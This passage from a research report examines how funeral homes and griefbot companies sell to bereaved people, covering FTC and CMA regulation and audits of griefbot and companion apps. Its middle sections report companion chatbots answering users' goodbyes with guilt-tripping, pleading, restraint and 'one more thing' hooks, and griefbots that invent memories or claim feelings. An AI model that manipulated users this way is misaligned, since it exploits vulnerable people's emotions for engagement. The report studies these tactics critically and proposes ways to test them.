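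These studies do not measure how much worse mourners' buying decisions are than other people's, or whether prolonged grief worsens them more than ordinary grief does. Measuring either would require a test in which bereaved people make choices with better and worse answers.

### How long any impairment lasts

Making companies wait before selling to bereaved people would help only if whatever impairs their decisions wears off during the wait. Shock and exhaustion probably ease for most people. Hwang, Blair and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion regulation in prolonged grief disorder in later life*, write that most older adults move from acute grief to a form integrated into their lives. That change isn't quite the same as recovering judgement. The researchers also point out that the field lacks brain scans that follow bereaved adults over time, and their own paper is a plan for such a study.

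A wait of a few weeks would end while grief was still severe for someone who goes on to develop prolonged grief disorder. It would help someone who lacks experience only if she used the time to learn something or ask a friend. It might not change the spending of someone who pays more out of love, since people in the funeral experiments did that without being bereaved.

It is also hard to say when the waiting period should begin. The relatives of intensive care patients were struggling before anyone had died, and a company can sell a griefbot to a dying man's family. In *Exploring Functional Impairment in Light of Prolonged Grief Disorder*, Nielsen, Christensen and colleagues (2020) recruited 1,622 relatives of terminally ill patients and assessed how well they functioned in daily life before and after the death. A similar study could ask relatives to make a small purchase with real money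 before the death, repeat the task a week, a month and six months afterward, and compare their choices with those of people who hadn't lost anyone. If the relatives chose badly at first and then recovered, the results would suggest how long the wait should be.

Regret would be easier to measure but less useful. In a study that NatCen reviewed, some of the 19 people who had made medical decisions for a dying relative felt guilt or regret months or years later, but that doesn't mean they decided badly. A bereaved person may likewise regret a griefbot they chose carefully.

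Until there are better data, the precautions that researchers take with bereaved people are a useful comparison. When Turley and O'Donohoe interviewed mourners about their dealings with businesses, they set a minimum of three months since the death. They approached no one directly. Friends, relatives and support groups mentioned the study first, and Turley then wrote to those who were interested rather than phoning, because a call might have put pressure on them. The researchers made an exception to the three-month rule for one person, bereaved only a month earlier, who had heard about the study and asked to take part. The company in case B contacts the widower after six days, without being asked, and is trying to sell him something.

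## The history of funeral selling and its regulation

Undertakers were selling to people in the first week of grief long before software companies were. Journalists and regulators have documented their sales methods, and regulators in the United States and Britain have tried to make those methods fairer. Funeral regulation therefore provides evidence, which we don't yet have for griefbots, of what happens when a government tries to protect mourners from a seller.

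### What Mitford and the FTC found

In 1963 the journalist Jessica Mitford published *The American Way of Death*, an attack on American undertakers that drew heavily on their trade magazines and sales manuals. She thought funeral buyers were unusually easy to sell to because they were disoriented, had no standard for judging what a casket should cost, had to decide on the spot, didn't know the law, and often had insurance money coming.

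The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, began its own investigation in 1972. The best short account of it is *Harry and Bryant Co. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1984), in which a federal appeals court, the Fourth Circuit, reviewed the FTC's work. The agency held 52 days of hearings, heard 315 witnesses and received more than 9,000 documents. It concluded that a significant number of funeral homes were treating customers unfairly, and its staff thought the industry dominated the state regulators who should have stopped this.

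The simplest sales method was to withhold prices. Many funeral homes resisted telling callers what a funeral cost, or refused. The family then had to visit, and by then the home often had the body, which made it impractical to go elsewhere. Decades later, the FTC's *Funeral Industry Practices Rule*, a 2022 notice about possible reforms, quoted a comment from a father who had been in this position after his four-year-old son died suddenly. He wrote that he had no way to negotiate because the funeral home already had his son and he couldn't walk out and begin shopping.

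Most funeral directors also quoted a single price for a package. Someone who had never arranged a funeral couldn't tell which items in it she needed. If she asked to leave something out, directors often refused.

Some funeral directors told families, usually falsely, that the law required embalming, a casket for a cremation, or a vault around the coffin in the grave. The casket claim was especially brazen because the family was paying for something that the crematorium would burn. A widow might question a salesman's suggestion that her husband would have wanted embalming, but she is unlikely to dispute what she believes is a legal requirement, and she has perhaps two days to check.

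Other homes embalmed the body without asking, then added the charge to the bill. Some also made money on cash advance items, such as flowers, which the home buys from someone else on the family's behalf. In an industry-sponsored study, 12 percent of Californian funeral directors admitted adding a mark-up or keeping a rebate from the supplier.

Mitford's best-known material describes the room where families chose a casket. One manual she quoted recommended a wide aisle, the "Avenue of Approach", that led customers to the right, towards caskets that cost somewhat more than average. The cheaper ones stood to the left, along "Resistance Lane". If a family thought the first casket too expensive, the salesman could show them one so much cheaper that they would be glad to choose one priced in between. A buyer who has never priced a casket will probably assume the range on display is normal, and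 the plain caskets look worse beside the polished ones.

James Reveley, a Texas mortician who had read Mitford, told a congressional subcommittee in 1980 that his training had been "a scientific approach to exploiting the condition of the bereaved". He had set up an alternative that sold burials in a pine box for $365, when the average American funeral cost about $1,400.

These methods are not all manipulation in the same sense. The false claim about the law is the clearest case, because it gives the buyer a false belief and depends on her not noticing. Refusing to quote prices is closer to making her easier to exploit, since it stops her from finding out what a competitor would charge. The showroom most resembles the obituary advert in case B, because the customer doesn't know why she is looking at a particular casket, even if nobody tells her anything untrue.

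### The industry's defence

Funeral directors have never accepted this picture of themselves. The Fourth Circuit allowed that many may have sincerely believed most families wanted embalming, and the industry's own study suggested that most did. But nearly 10 percent of buyers would have declined it if asked. Sincere belief is a fairly good defence of a director's character, but it does little to justify charging families for embalming without asking them, since asking would have cost him nothing.

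*Let It Lie* (Genereaux and Lemasters, 2024) is the best recent statement of the industry's case. Lemasters is a funeral director and a lawyer for several trade associations. *Let It Lie* cites a consulting firm's 2018 analysis in which 96 percent of customers rated their funeral experience as superior or above average. In 2021, funerals accounted for only 0.02 percent of the complaints in a national database that the FTC maintains. Only 7 to 8 percent of customers said price was their main reason for choosing a funeral home, and most went back to a home they had used before.

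These figures are evidence against the claim that most funeral customers feel cheated, but they are much weaker evidence that customers paid a fair price. A family that contacted only one funeral home can't know what others would have charged, and may be grateful to a kind director who overcharged them. The complaints figure is also a share of millions of complaints about all kinds of businesses, and most people buy very few funerals. The percentage on price doesn't show whether customers ignored it because they didn't care or because they couldn't face comparing prices that week.

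Griefbot companies will be able to produce similar numbers. The woman in case C might give the imitation of her mother five stars on the same evening that she subscribed because of its plea to stay.

### The Funeral Rule

The FTC issued its Funeral Rule in 1982, and it came fully into force in April 1984. Under the rule, a funeral home must give anyone who asks in person about a funeral an itemised price list to keep. It must also show a separate list of casket prices before it shows the caskets. This weakens the showroom trick, since a buyer who has read the list knows that the cheap caskets exist even if she can't see them. The funeral home must answer questions about prices by telephone and, once the family has finished choosing, give them an itemised statement of their choices and what they cost.

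The Rule also bans false claims about what the law or the cemetery requires. A funeral home can't insist on a casket for a direct cremation, which is a cremation without a viewing or ceremony beforehand. It generally needs permission before it embalms anyone for a fee. It can't make customers buy one item to get another, except for a mandatory basic services fee. The revised edition of Mitford's book, published in 1998 after her death, criticized that exception because a home can put as much of its overhead as it likes into the fee.

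Funeral homes challenged the Rule in court before it had fully taken effect. They argued that the FTC had limited their witnesses and their chances to cross-examine, and that one commissioner was biased because he had served on the board of a consumer group. They also argued that the FTC had too little evidence and that compulsory price lists violated their right to free speech. The Fourth Circuit rejected every argument and upheld the whole Rule.

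The Funeral Rule let families decline a funeral home's casket and buy a cheaper one elsewhere. Some homes got around this by charging a "handling fee" for caskets they hadn't sold. The FTC banned these fees when it amended the Rule in 1994. Pennsylvania's funeral directors sued over the ban and lost.

### Whether funeral homes obey it

The FTC sends investigators posing as customers to funeral homes. In one round of visits, it found that 31 of 133 homes in nine states had failed to disclose prices as the Rule requires. In later visits, which began in 2018, 17 of 90 homes failed, or about one in five. By then the Rule had been in force for more than thirty years, and a home can comply with it by handing over a sheet of paper.

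In 2023, FTC staff called 278 randomly selected funeral homes, mostly asking about cremation, and tried each one up to three times during business hours and three times outside them. The FTC reported that they never got a price from 21 homes during business hours or from 73 after hours. Half of the homes gave estimates or ranges in answer to at least some questions, and at least 37 quoted different prices for the same service on different calls. The FTC sent warning letters to 39 homes, which could face penalties of up to $51,744 per violation if they kept breaking the rules. Only one of those 39 had made a false claim about embalming. That is encouraging, but the callers were asking about prices, so embalming wouldn't have come up on every call.

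Funeral homes that break the Rule have often been able to enter a training programme, the Funeral Rule Offenders Program, instead of facing a lawsuit. SevenPonds' *Funeral Homes Continue to Violate the FTC’s Funeral Rule* (2026) cites a critic who believes the programme has let violations flourish.

### Whether it lowered what people spend

The FTC hoped that itemised prices would reduce spending, either because families would buy less or because funeral homes would compete. Daniel, an FTC economist, tested this in *An Analysis of the Funeral Rule Using Consumer Survey Data* (1988). He compared 1,186 people who had arranged a funeral shortly before a 1981 survey with 991 who had done so shortly before a 1987 survey. After he adjusted for inflation, income, the type of funeral and other factors, the 1987 group had spent about 9 percent more.

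Daniel points out that this doesn't show the Rule raised spending, because many other things changed in those six years. He also compared states. Some already had similar rules in 1981, so if the federal Rule saved people money, spending should have risen less in the states that had none. He found no such pattern. He also found that, among 1987 customers, those who received the price list spent no less than those who didn't.

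In a result more favorable to the Rule, the study found that people who learned the prices before choosing a casket spent significantly less than people who learned them later. The Rule may have helped more people learn prices early, since their share rose from about 61 percent to about 68 percent. But thrifty people may ask about prices sooner, which could explain the lower spending. Even if learning prices early does save money, an increase of about 7 customers in 100 would barely change average spending.

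Compliance was also patchy. Only about a third of the 1987 customers had a funeral director who provided both documents properly and made no false claims. But customers of the compliant homes spent no less than the others, so patchy compliance can't be the whole explanation. A likelier explanation is that few people in either year contacted more than one funeral home, so most buyers couldn't use price lists to compare homes.

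Later evidence doesn't show that the Rule made funerals cheaper. The Independent Institute, a free-market think tank, describes a 1990 study by Fred McChesney in which average spending rose by several hundred dollars after the Rule. *State Funeral Regulations* (2015), which examines state rules rather than the federal Rule, suggests that several kinds of state restriction raise funeral costs. It also finds that funeral businesses took in about $1,250 less per death in states with a special licence for direct disposition, meaning simple burial or cremation.

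Lower spending was only one of the Rule's aims, and perhaps not the best one, so a failure to reduce spending doesn't show that the Rule failed. The families in the funeral-contract study described earlier chose more expensive funerals for relatives than people chose for themselves, and a price list gives them no reason to stop. The Rule was also supposed to keep people from paying for things they didn't want or had bought because of a lie. In Daniel's 1987 survey, customers reported false claims about embalming or caskets no more than about 10 percent of the time. Nobody seems to have measured the rate before the Rule in a way that would show how much the Rule contributed to this.

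### The stalled move to online prices

The FTC wrote the Funeral Rule before the web existed, so it covers price disclosure on paper and by telephone. In 2020 the agency opened a review and asked whether funeral homes should have to post their prices online. Most of the comments came from individuals, hundreds of whom supported the requirement.

Few funeral homes post their prices voluntarily. The FTC's *Shopping for Funeral Services Online* (2022) reviewed 187 funeral websites and found no prices on 61 percent and a full price list on about 24 percent. Listed prices for a direct cremation ranged from $595 to $4,760. A California study cited in the FTC's 2022 notice found that the median price of a direct cremation was $1,695 at homes that hid their prices and $1,295 at homes that displayed them prominently. Hiding prices may let a home charge more, but cheaper homes also have the most reason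 to advertise their prices, so the gap doesn't show how much customers would save if homes were required to post them.

The industry mostly objects to requiring funeral homes to post prices online. The National Funeral Directors Association stresses in its *Download a Handout on the FTC Review of the Funeral Rule* that almost 90 percent of funeral homes are small family businesses. Genereaux and Lemasters argue that online prices can mislead. They describe a company that advertised low prices, charged much more, arranged services that could be hours away from the customer, and threatened not to return people's ashes. A court ordered it to pay $275,000. This case seems a better argument for enforcement than against disclosure, because the company posted its prices voluntarily, and a false price is easier to prove when it is posted on a website than when it is quoted over the phone.

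The FTC published its notice of possible changes in 2022 and held a workshop in September 2023. SevenPonds reports that the FTC had made no final changes as of 2026 and that the next routine review isn't due until 2030, though the agency could act sooner. The FTC's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Proposed Collection; Comment Request; Extension* (2026), a routine paperwork notice from May, lists the Rule's main duties, which don't include posting prices online. The FTC's cost estimates for the existing duties total about $5.7 million a year across the industry, or less than $2 for each death in the country.

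### The British investigation

Britain had no equivalent of the Funeral Rule when the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) carried out the market investigation for which it commissioned the NatCen review. The CMA's *Funerals Market Investigation* (2020) covers funerals bought around the time of a death (at-need) but not plans paid for in advance (pre-need).

Funeral directors' prices had risen by an average of 5 percent a year for 13 years, well above general inflation and enough to nearly double them. Crematorium fees had risen by 6 percent a year for ten years. The two biggest chains, Co-op and Dignity, charged on average roughly £800 and £1,400 more than other firms. The CMA estimated that between 2014 and 2018 customers across much of the market overpaid by at least £400 per funeral.

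The CMA traced this largely to the buying habits that the NatCen review had described. A firm that a family went back to might have changed hands since they last used it. Funeral directors often gave prices late in the conversation, and families were very unlikely to switch once they had sat down with a director. Most people wrongly believed that the state regulated funeral directors. The CMA put some of this down to grief, but also to social pressure, haste, inexperience and uncertainty about what the dead person wanted. It insisted that none of this was a failure on the customers' part.

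The CMA considered controlling funeral prices. It thought better information probably wouldn't be enough, because bereaved people have such trouble engaging with price at all. Then the pandemic changed the cost of funerals and what the law allowed at them, and the CMA decided it couldn't design workable controls. The BBC's *'Serious concerns' remain over funeral pricing* reports that smaller funeral directors objected even to the CMA's suggestion of a later second investigation, which they called disruptive.

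The rules the CMA imposed in 2021 mostly require transparency. Funeral directors must publish a standard price list, including one headline price for a defined basic funeral, so that customers can compare prices for the same service. They must disclose who ultimately owns the business. They can't pay hospitals, hospices or care homes to send them customers, or solicit business through contracts with the police or coroners. The CMA also recommended that governments inspect funeral directors, as Scotland was already arranging to do, because families can't see how staff treat a body.

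Four years later, the CMA's *Funerals sector Annual review of market outcomes* (2025) reached a conclusion much like Daniel's, finding no evidence that people were shopping around significantly more or that the new rules had directly lowered prices. Average revenue per funeral at the larger firms rose by less than inflation between 2021 and 2024, but this may have had more to do with the growing popularity of cheap, unattended cremations. In 2024, revenue per funeral at firms with ten or more branches was again rising faster than inflation.

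The CMA nevertheless decided against price controls and a second investigation, and it stopped publishing annual reviews. It gave three main reasons. Price rises had slowed. Nobody inspected quality in most of the UK, so firms might respond to a price cap by lowering standards in ways families couldn't see. And a firm could avoid a cap on one package by creating and promoting a slightly different one. This last problem would be worse with griefbots, since a software company can quickly create a new subscription tier.

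### How a griefbot differs from a funeral

| | Funeral | Griefbot |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | Usually days or weeks, because of the body | None, unless the company creates one |
| Payment | Usually one large bill | Often a subscription, which can go up |
| Need or option | Somebody has to deal with the body | Nobody has to buy one |
| Judging quality | Families can see the ceremony but not the care of the body | Users can judge the likeness but not the effect on their grief |
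| Contact after the sale | Mostly ends with the funeral | Continues, often in the dead person's voice |

A griefbot sale is easier to regulate than a funeral sale because it has no natural deadline. A family cannot wait three months to arrange a burial, but a widower loses fairly little by waiting that long for a chatbot. Price disclosure may also work somewhat better for griefbots than it has for funerals, where buyers ignore price lists partly because they are in a hurry and the funeral home already has the body. Someone choosing a griefbot can compare companies from home over several weeks, or ask a friend to do it for her. A company can take away that time by inventing a deadline, such as a discount that expires at midnight or a trial that deletes the simulation of her mother when it ends.

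Price lists don't suit griefbot subscriptions well, though. A funeral home can state the whole cost before anyone signs. Bianca's imaginary griefbot costs 50 euros a month, which is 600 euros for a year and 3,000 for five, and on the first day she can't know how long she will subscribe or what the company will charge once she is attached. A funeral customer is in the weakest position at the start, when the home has the body, but that may be when a griefbot customer is in her strongest.

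Nobody needs a griefbot, so a company can't say that the law requires one, but it can still invent a need, for instance by telling a mourner that people who talk to their dead recover faster. The Funeral Rule's bans on particular false statements look most useful here, because an investigator can check whether a company made a specific claim without settling what manipulation is or how much grief impairs judgement. The right to decline items is worth copying for similar reasons. A son might want his father's recorded stories without the notifications or the sponsored suggestions, but a company could sell only the whole package, as funeral homes did in the 1970s.

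Quality is harder to compare. Mourners can find out in ten minutes whether a griefbot sounds like their mother, which is more than a family can learn about a mortuary. But a good likeness doesn't show that the product is good for them, just as a beautiful service doesn't show that the staff treated the body with respect. A free trial should help people judge the product, but they also become attached to it during the trial.

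The British ban on paying hospitals for referrals could be adapted to griefbots with little change, since griefbot companies may look for customers through funeral homes, as You, Only Virtual did. A family that trusts its funeral director would probably trust a griefbot the director recommended, and wouldn't guess that the director was earning a commission on it.

The funeral rules barely cover conversations after the sale. The FTC built its Rule around one meeting, which begins with a price list and ends with an itemised statement. After that meeting, the director has few chances to sell the family anything more. The plea to stay in case C could come months after the customer had read every disclosure a regulator might require. A rule for griefbots would have to cover what the product says in everyday use, and funeral regulation offers no model for that.

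Inspecting a griefbot company would also differ from inspecting a funeral home. An FTC investigator who visits a funeral home sees roughly what a widow would see. Opening a griefbot account would be even easier, and the investigator could save every word, but the company's software may treat a new account differently from an old one. The investigator might never see the message it sends to a woman who has talked to an imitation of her mother every night for six months.

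## Audits of products on sale and experiments on emotional pressure

Two researchers in Britain opened accounts with four griefbot products and recorded what happened, though they were more interested in memory than in sales. A larger American study looked at what other companion apps do when a user says goodbye, the moment that matters in case C.

### Four griefbots tested from the inside

Kidd and Nieto McAvoy spent about two days with each of Almaya, HereAfter AI, Séance AI and You, Only Virtual, mostly in autumn 2024. They recorded 20 memories for each of the two archives, Almaya and HereAfter AI. They gave Séance AI their own WhatsApp messages and emails, and gave You, Only Virtual the same texts plus some long voice notes. On Séance AI they played mourners contacting a composite person built from their own data, and on the other three services they played living people preparing for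 their deaths. They recruited no one else, to avoid harming people who might be grieving.

Séance AI asked for the date and cause of death and then avoided discussing them. It used emojis to talk about a drowning. *Can you really talk to the dead using AI?* (Nieto McAvoy, 2025) quotes an exchange in which a bot called its death "all a bit foggy now" and suggested a cheerier subject. The bot from You, Only Virtual slipped between first and third person. The intended user of one of the cloned voices found it "too posh". Sometimes a system made up a memory.

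Kidd and Nieto McAvoy describe the companies' practices as often deceptive and commercially exploitative. Their tests support the charge of deception better than the charge of exploitation. One bot wrote "I miss you too", which claims a feeling nobody has, whether or not the user knows it is a program. To show exploitation, they would have had to compare what customers pay with what they get. They don't report testing what happens when a user says goodbye or stops paying, and their two days of testing were too short to see how a company treats a widow who has subscribed for six months. The language models behind these products have also improved much since 2024, so today's griefbots may be less clumsy and more persuasive.

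### Prices, trials and promises

HereAfter AI is the real product closest to the archive in case A. In July 2024 the software directory Tekpon listed three plans at $3.99, $5.99 and $7.99 a month, or $99, $159 and $199 as a single payment. TopAI.tools' *What is HereAfter AI?* listed the same monthly prices in June 2026. At these prices, paying monthly costs more than the single payment after 25 to 27 months. A woman of 70 who records her stories for her grandchildren will probably want the recordings kept for much longer, so paying monthly is likely to cost her family more.

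According to HereAfter AI's *How does HereAfter work?*, customers who cancel by email during the 14-day free trial pay nothing. After that, the company bills their card every month until they email to cancel. This is easy, but they have to remember to do it, and bereaved people often put decisions off. The risk of unwanted charges is smaller here than for a griefbot made after a death, because many of the buyers are recording their own lives.

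HereAfter AI lets relatives listen for free as long as someone pays for the subscription. If the subscriber can no longer pay, an authorised family member can take over the payments, so a son who never chose the product may have to keep paying to hear his mother's stories. The company promises that every customer will be able to download the recordings if it closes. While it stays open, it offers audio files on request to customers on its top plan. A file would give the son much of the protection that Lindemann's Stella lacks, because the company couldn't raise its price or take it away.

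Séance AI, which launched in May 2023, charges differently. AE Studio's *Seance AI*, a page by the product's maker, explains that the team moved from a monthly subscription towards payment per session because it wanted people to have one farewell conversation rather than a lasting relationship. The free version stores conversations for up to a month, and a paid version adds a cloned voice and moving photographs. Payment per session protects people who forget to cancel subscriptions. But the company still earns more if a user comes back, so it would profit from a griefbot that left something unsaid at the end of each session.

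AE Studio says it designed the product to be transparent, and that admitting it is a simulation is more honest than implying that it has captured a soul. But in its sales copy, the company promises to recreate "the essence" of the dead and offers customers "closure, comfort, and healing". The designer, Jarren Rocks, told Futurism that the team wanted it to sound "as magical and as mystical as possible". The results the company lists are press coverage and a reviewer's opinion that the first reply was about 80 percent convincing as her late father, neither of which is evidence that anybody found closure.

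In a press release, You, Only Virtual offers nearly the opposite: "at least digitally, you never have to say goodbye." The company admits in the same passage that the dead person will never be physically present again. It also says its griefbots work inside the messaging channels people already use, so a message from an imitation of a dead husband could arrive among messages from living friends.

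Some sellers charge once for a finished product. In December 2023 the Chinese company Super Brain charged $1,400 to $2,800 for a basic chat avatar, and according to *Conversing With the Departed* it later cut the price to between $700 and $1,400. Fortune (2026) reports that Lee Geon Hui wrote a message to his father and hired Vaice, a company in Seoul, to make a short video of Lee's late grandfather delivering it. The father may be moved by words that his own father never said, but the video ends by itself and can't be used to keep him in a conversation.

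### Advertising plans and practice

In a 2025 NPR report carried by The Public's Radio, Alex Quinn of StoryFile's parent company suggested that avatars could probe users for information, for example by asking about their favourite athlete or which jerseys they might like. He was also "absolutely interested" in advert breaks between parts of a conversation, like those on television. But he thought having a griefbot endorse products would damage the company's reputation.

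The avatar's questions seem worse than the advert breaks. A viewer recognises an advert break, but a grandson who tells his grandmother's avatar about his favourite team may think he is just chatting. He would be giving a company market research because he trusts his grandmother, which is close to what happens in case D.

SevenPonds' *Will AI “Deadbots” Change How We Grieve?* reports that You, Only Virtual might make non-paying users watch a short advert before they talk to the dead person. Its founder, Justin Harrison, defends the company by pointing to its free version, but that is where these adverts would appear. He was also considering having the bots drop targeted adverts into conversations, as in case D.

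These are plans, and as of December 2026 no public report describes a specialist griefbot that carries adverts. General chatbots do carry them. The New Republic's *AI Is Going to Revolutionize Advertising in the Worst Imaginable Way* describes "sponsored" boxes in ChatGPT for users on the free plan or the cheapest subscription. Some mourners make griefbots in ChatGPT, so one of them could see such a box beneath a reply written as his dead cousin, although the reply itself wouldn't recommend the product.

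The AI researcher James Hutson expects people to get used to adverts in griefbots, as they did to adverts on streaming services they pay for. He points out that Fred Astaire appeared in vacuum cleaner commercials in the 1990s, after his death. But few viewers were related to Astaire, and the commercials couldn't use anything viewers had told him in private.

### How companion apps answer a goodbye

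People often say goodbye to a chatbot instead of just closing the app, which gives the company a chance to respond before they leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) found farewells in 23 percent of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12 percent of conversations in two other datasets. The share was higher in longer conversations and exceeded half in some of the longest.

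The team then audited six popular companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends, partners or fictional characters. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the user. After four exchanges, the researchers sent a farewell from a prepared list, such as "I think I'll log off now", and saved the reply. They did this in 200 separate conversations for each app. Two people independently judged whether each reply was manipulative.

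The share of replies classed as manipulative was 59 percent for PolyBuzz, 57 percent for Talkie, 31 percent for Replika, 26.5 percent for Character.ai and 13.5 percent for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, is a wellness product from a public benefit corporation, a company whose legal purpose includes a public good. None of its 200 replies was classed as manipulative, so a true rate above about 1.5 percent is unlikely.

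The paper's overall figure of 37 percent comes from the first five apps, where 374 of 1,000 replies were manipulative. Some accounts still repeat the 43 percent given in an earlier version. Including Flourish doesn't explain the difference, because its 200 replies lower the share to 31 percent. For the five apps, 37 percent is the better figure because it matches the counts in the latest version.

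The audit has some weaknesses. The apps' replies were real, but GPT-4o played the users, and its short conversations may not resemble a relationship that has lasted months. On three of the apps, the researchers tested popular characters, some of whom, such as a vampire who grabs the user's arm, may be possessive because users enjoy the drama.

The audit also can't show whether anybody designed these replies or whether the models picked them up in training. Flourish had no adverts or paid extras, but advertising doesn't explain the differences among the other five apps, since Chai carried adverts and had the lowest rate of them. Still, Flourish's result shows that a companion app can politely let people leave.

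### Whether the messages keep people talking

De Freitas and colleagues sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics and tested five of them in an experiment. The table combines results from the audit and that experiment, except for the last column, which comes from a later experiment.

| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies | Messages after goodbye | Seconds after goodbye | Intention to quit (0–100) |
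|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain goodbye) | "Goodbye and take care" | – | 0.2 | 16 | 46 |
| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 1.0 | 43 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 21% | 0.9 | 42 | 70 |
| Pressure to respond | "You're just going to leave?" | 20% | 1.5 | 55 | 60 |
| Fear of missing out | "I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 3.6 | 98 | 43 |
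| Restraint | "No, you're not going" | 13% | 1.6 | 63 | 74 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Carries on talking | 3% | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

*The shares add up to more than 100 percent because some replies used several tactics.*

In this experiment, 1,161 American adults chatted for 15 minutes with a GPT-4 chatbot called Jessie. A pop-up then told them their required time was over and asked them to choose one of three farewells. Jessie answered with a plain goodbye or one of the five tactics, chosen at random. Participants could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. The researchers paid a small bonus for extra time but didn't mention it beforehand, so nobody stayed to earn it.

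All five tactics kept people talking longer than the plain goodbye did. The paper reports a rise in engagement of up to 14 times, which comes from the "one more thing" message. People who received it sent an average of 3.6 more messages, compared with 0.23 after a plain goodbye. The multiple is large because hardly anyone replies to a plain goodbye. The difference was about three messages and 82 seconds. The "one more thing" message also invites a reply, so a curious "Sure what is it?" already counts as one message.

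Many of those who stayed still meant to leave. The team read 250 conversations in which people had sent at least one more message, and in about three-quarters the person repeated that they were going. More than 40 percent replied politely. After Jessie pleaded about being left alone, one participant wrote "You have been more than enough." Others were irritated, including one who told Jessie, "you're going to stop existing lol".

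The researchers also asked participants how they felt. Curiosity seemed to explain why the "one more thing" message worked. Angry people wrote more without staying longer, perhaps because they paused only to complain. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained the extra messages or time. The enjoyment result matters most for the charge of manipulation, since a company could otherwise say that people stayed for fun.

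A second experiment, with 1,160 people, supported this. The "one more thing" message raised curiosity by 15 to 18 points on a 100-point scale and made no clear difference to enjoyment. It worked about as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. The explanations are less certain than the effects, because the team randomised only the messages and asked about people's feelings afterwards.

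### What the tactics cost the company

In the last experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange with an imaginary companion app and rated it. The needy message and the one about restraint made people much more inclined to quit the app, warn others about it and say that the company deserved to be sued. The "one more thing" message had none of these effects. People who say they would quit an imaginary app might not quit a real one, so the actual harm to companies could be smaller. (The three experiments had 3,458 participants in all, although the paper's abstract gives 3,300.)

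An unscrupulous company could learn from this to make its bots tease customers instead of begging them. In Harvard Gazette's *I exist solely for you, remember?* (2025), De Freitas advises companies to reconsider these tactics, but also suggests "maybe only using some of them rather than others". That is reasonable advice for protecting a company's reputation, but it doesn't help customers.

De Freitas tells Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that people aren't very good at noticing when a chatbot manipulates them in this way. His own results, though, suggest that at least some participants noticed the manipulation and didn't much mind. They rated the "one more thing" message as more manipulative than a plain goodbye, but it didn't put them off the app.

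Noticing manipulation may still offer some protection. In a summary of an April 2026 talk, De Freitas reports that people are less likely to stay out of curiosity when they think a message is meant to manipulate them. This fits the case of Bianca, who lost interest in the imitation of her grandmother once she recognised the advert.

### From companion apps to griefbots

De Freitas and colleagues didn't specifically recruit bereaved people, and Jessie didn't imitate anyone the participants had lost. The audit is directly relevant to some mourners, because people have built griefbots on Replika and Character.ai. But it didn't test characters that users had modelled on a dead relative, and these might answer a goodbye differently.

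Critics of griefbots should be careful with the 14-fold figure. The plea in case C, "Don't go yet, love. Stay with me," is most like the needy message, which had one of the weakest effects in the experiment and made people want to quit.

A plea to stay would probably have a stronger effect in a dead mother's voice. De Freitas and colleagues doubted from the start that guilt would matter much in their study, because people mostly feel it towards those they are close to, and participants had known the chatbot, Jessie, for only 15 minutes. A daughter may have felt guilty at the end of every visit to her mother for years. But the plea could fail if it was out of character. If her mother always hurried her off the phone, a bot that begged her to stay would remind her that a company had built it.

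A griefbot's version of the "one more thing" message could be worse. Many bereaved people have questions they never got to ask, and few would find it easy to close the app after reading "Before you go, there's something I never told you." The griefbot would have to invent the secret. If mourners reacted like the people in the last experiment, the message would also do the company little harm.

The experiments counted messages and measured how long participants stayed, and nobody had to decide whether to buy anything. Someone might stay another minute and a half and still refuse the subscription. But a short delay in leaving could matter a lot on the last evening of a free trial, when the next step is to enter a card number.

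No audit or experiment published in 2026 seems to have tested farewell pressure on mourners. Manning and colleagues' study came closest in one respect, because its participants talked to imitations of their own dead, but it compared modes of speaking, not farewells. *Remember You* (2026) reports on people who use griefbots in their own lives. One of them called hers "a crutch" that made her feel her grandmother was by her side, a kind of attachment nobody could form with Jessie in 15 minutes.

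### What a test with mourners would need

Researchers could measure how often griefbots put pressure on people who are leaving, and they wouldn't need to involve any mourners. They could make griefbots from their own data, as Kidd and Nieto McAvoy did, and say goodbye to each one 200 times, as in the companion-app audit. They should use some new accounts, some several months old, and some close to the end of a free trial, when the company has the most to gain from a plea. These tests would not show how mourners respond.

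To find that out, researchers would have to randomly assign bereaved people to four groups. Two groups would talk to a griefbot of their own relative and two to a friendly stranger like Jessie. In each pair, one group would get a warm, plain goodbye and the other a plea to stay. If the plea delayed people much more when it came from the relative, the difference would show how much the dead person's voice adds to the plea's effect. Participants should leave when they want to, not when a pop-up tells them. The researchers should also record whether participants spend their own money, and how they are sleeping and grieving some weeks later.

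The experiment would have to be large. Jessie's needy message increased the number of messages by 0.43 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people in a group differ). To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of size *d* between two groups, researchers need about 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² people in each, which here comes to 85. Showing that the effect is twice as large when the chatbot imitates a dead relative would take about 170 people in each of four groups, or 680 in total. Half of them would need a griefbot made for them, compared with the 16 that Manning and colleagues made.

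Ethics would be a bigger obstacle than cost. The experiment would make some bereaved people listen to an imitation of their mother or husband begging them to stay. Participants who were warned might see through the plea and react less, but without a warning, the researchers would be deceiving people in grief. Participants could also become attached to the griefbot and feel they were losing the person again when the study ended.

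A safer experiment would remove emotional pressure rather than add it. If an audit found a griefbot that sends pleading messages when users try to leave, the company could replace them with a plain goodbye for a randomly chosen half of its users. Nobody would get a worse message than before, and researchers could see whether the users who still got the pleas talked for longer, slept less or kept paying for a subscription they had meant to cancel. The company would have to agree to the experiment and let outsiders publish the results, which companies have less reason to do the more they profit from such messages.

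## Interviews, surveys and case reports of people who have used griefbots

Researchers and journalists have interviewed people who used griefbots to talk to an imitation of someone they had lost. These users describe what the experience is like, but few mention how the griefbot was sold to them.

### A first conversation

Manning and colleagues recruited 16 participants through social media and by asking participants to suggest others. All were willing to talk to an AI version of someone they had lost. Each participant spent about 20 minutes with a griefbot in first-person mode and about 20 minutes with one in third-person mode, in random order, and then compared them in an interview. The researchers told participants that this was a simulation and introduced the colleague who would pass on GPT-4's replies, which took 60 to 90 seconds to arrive.

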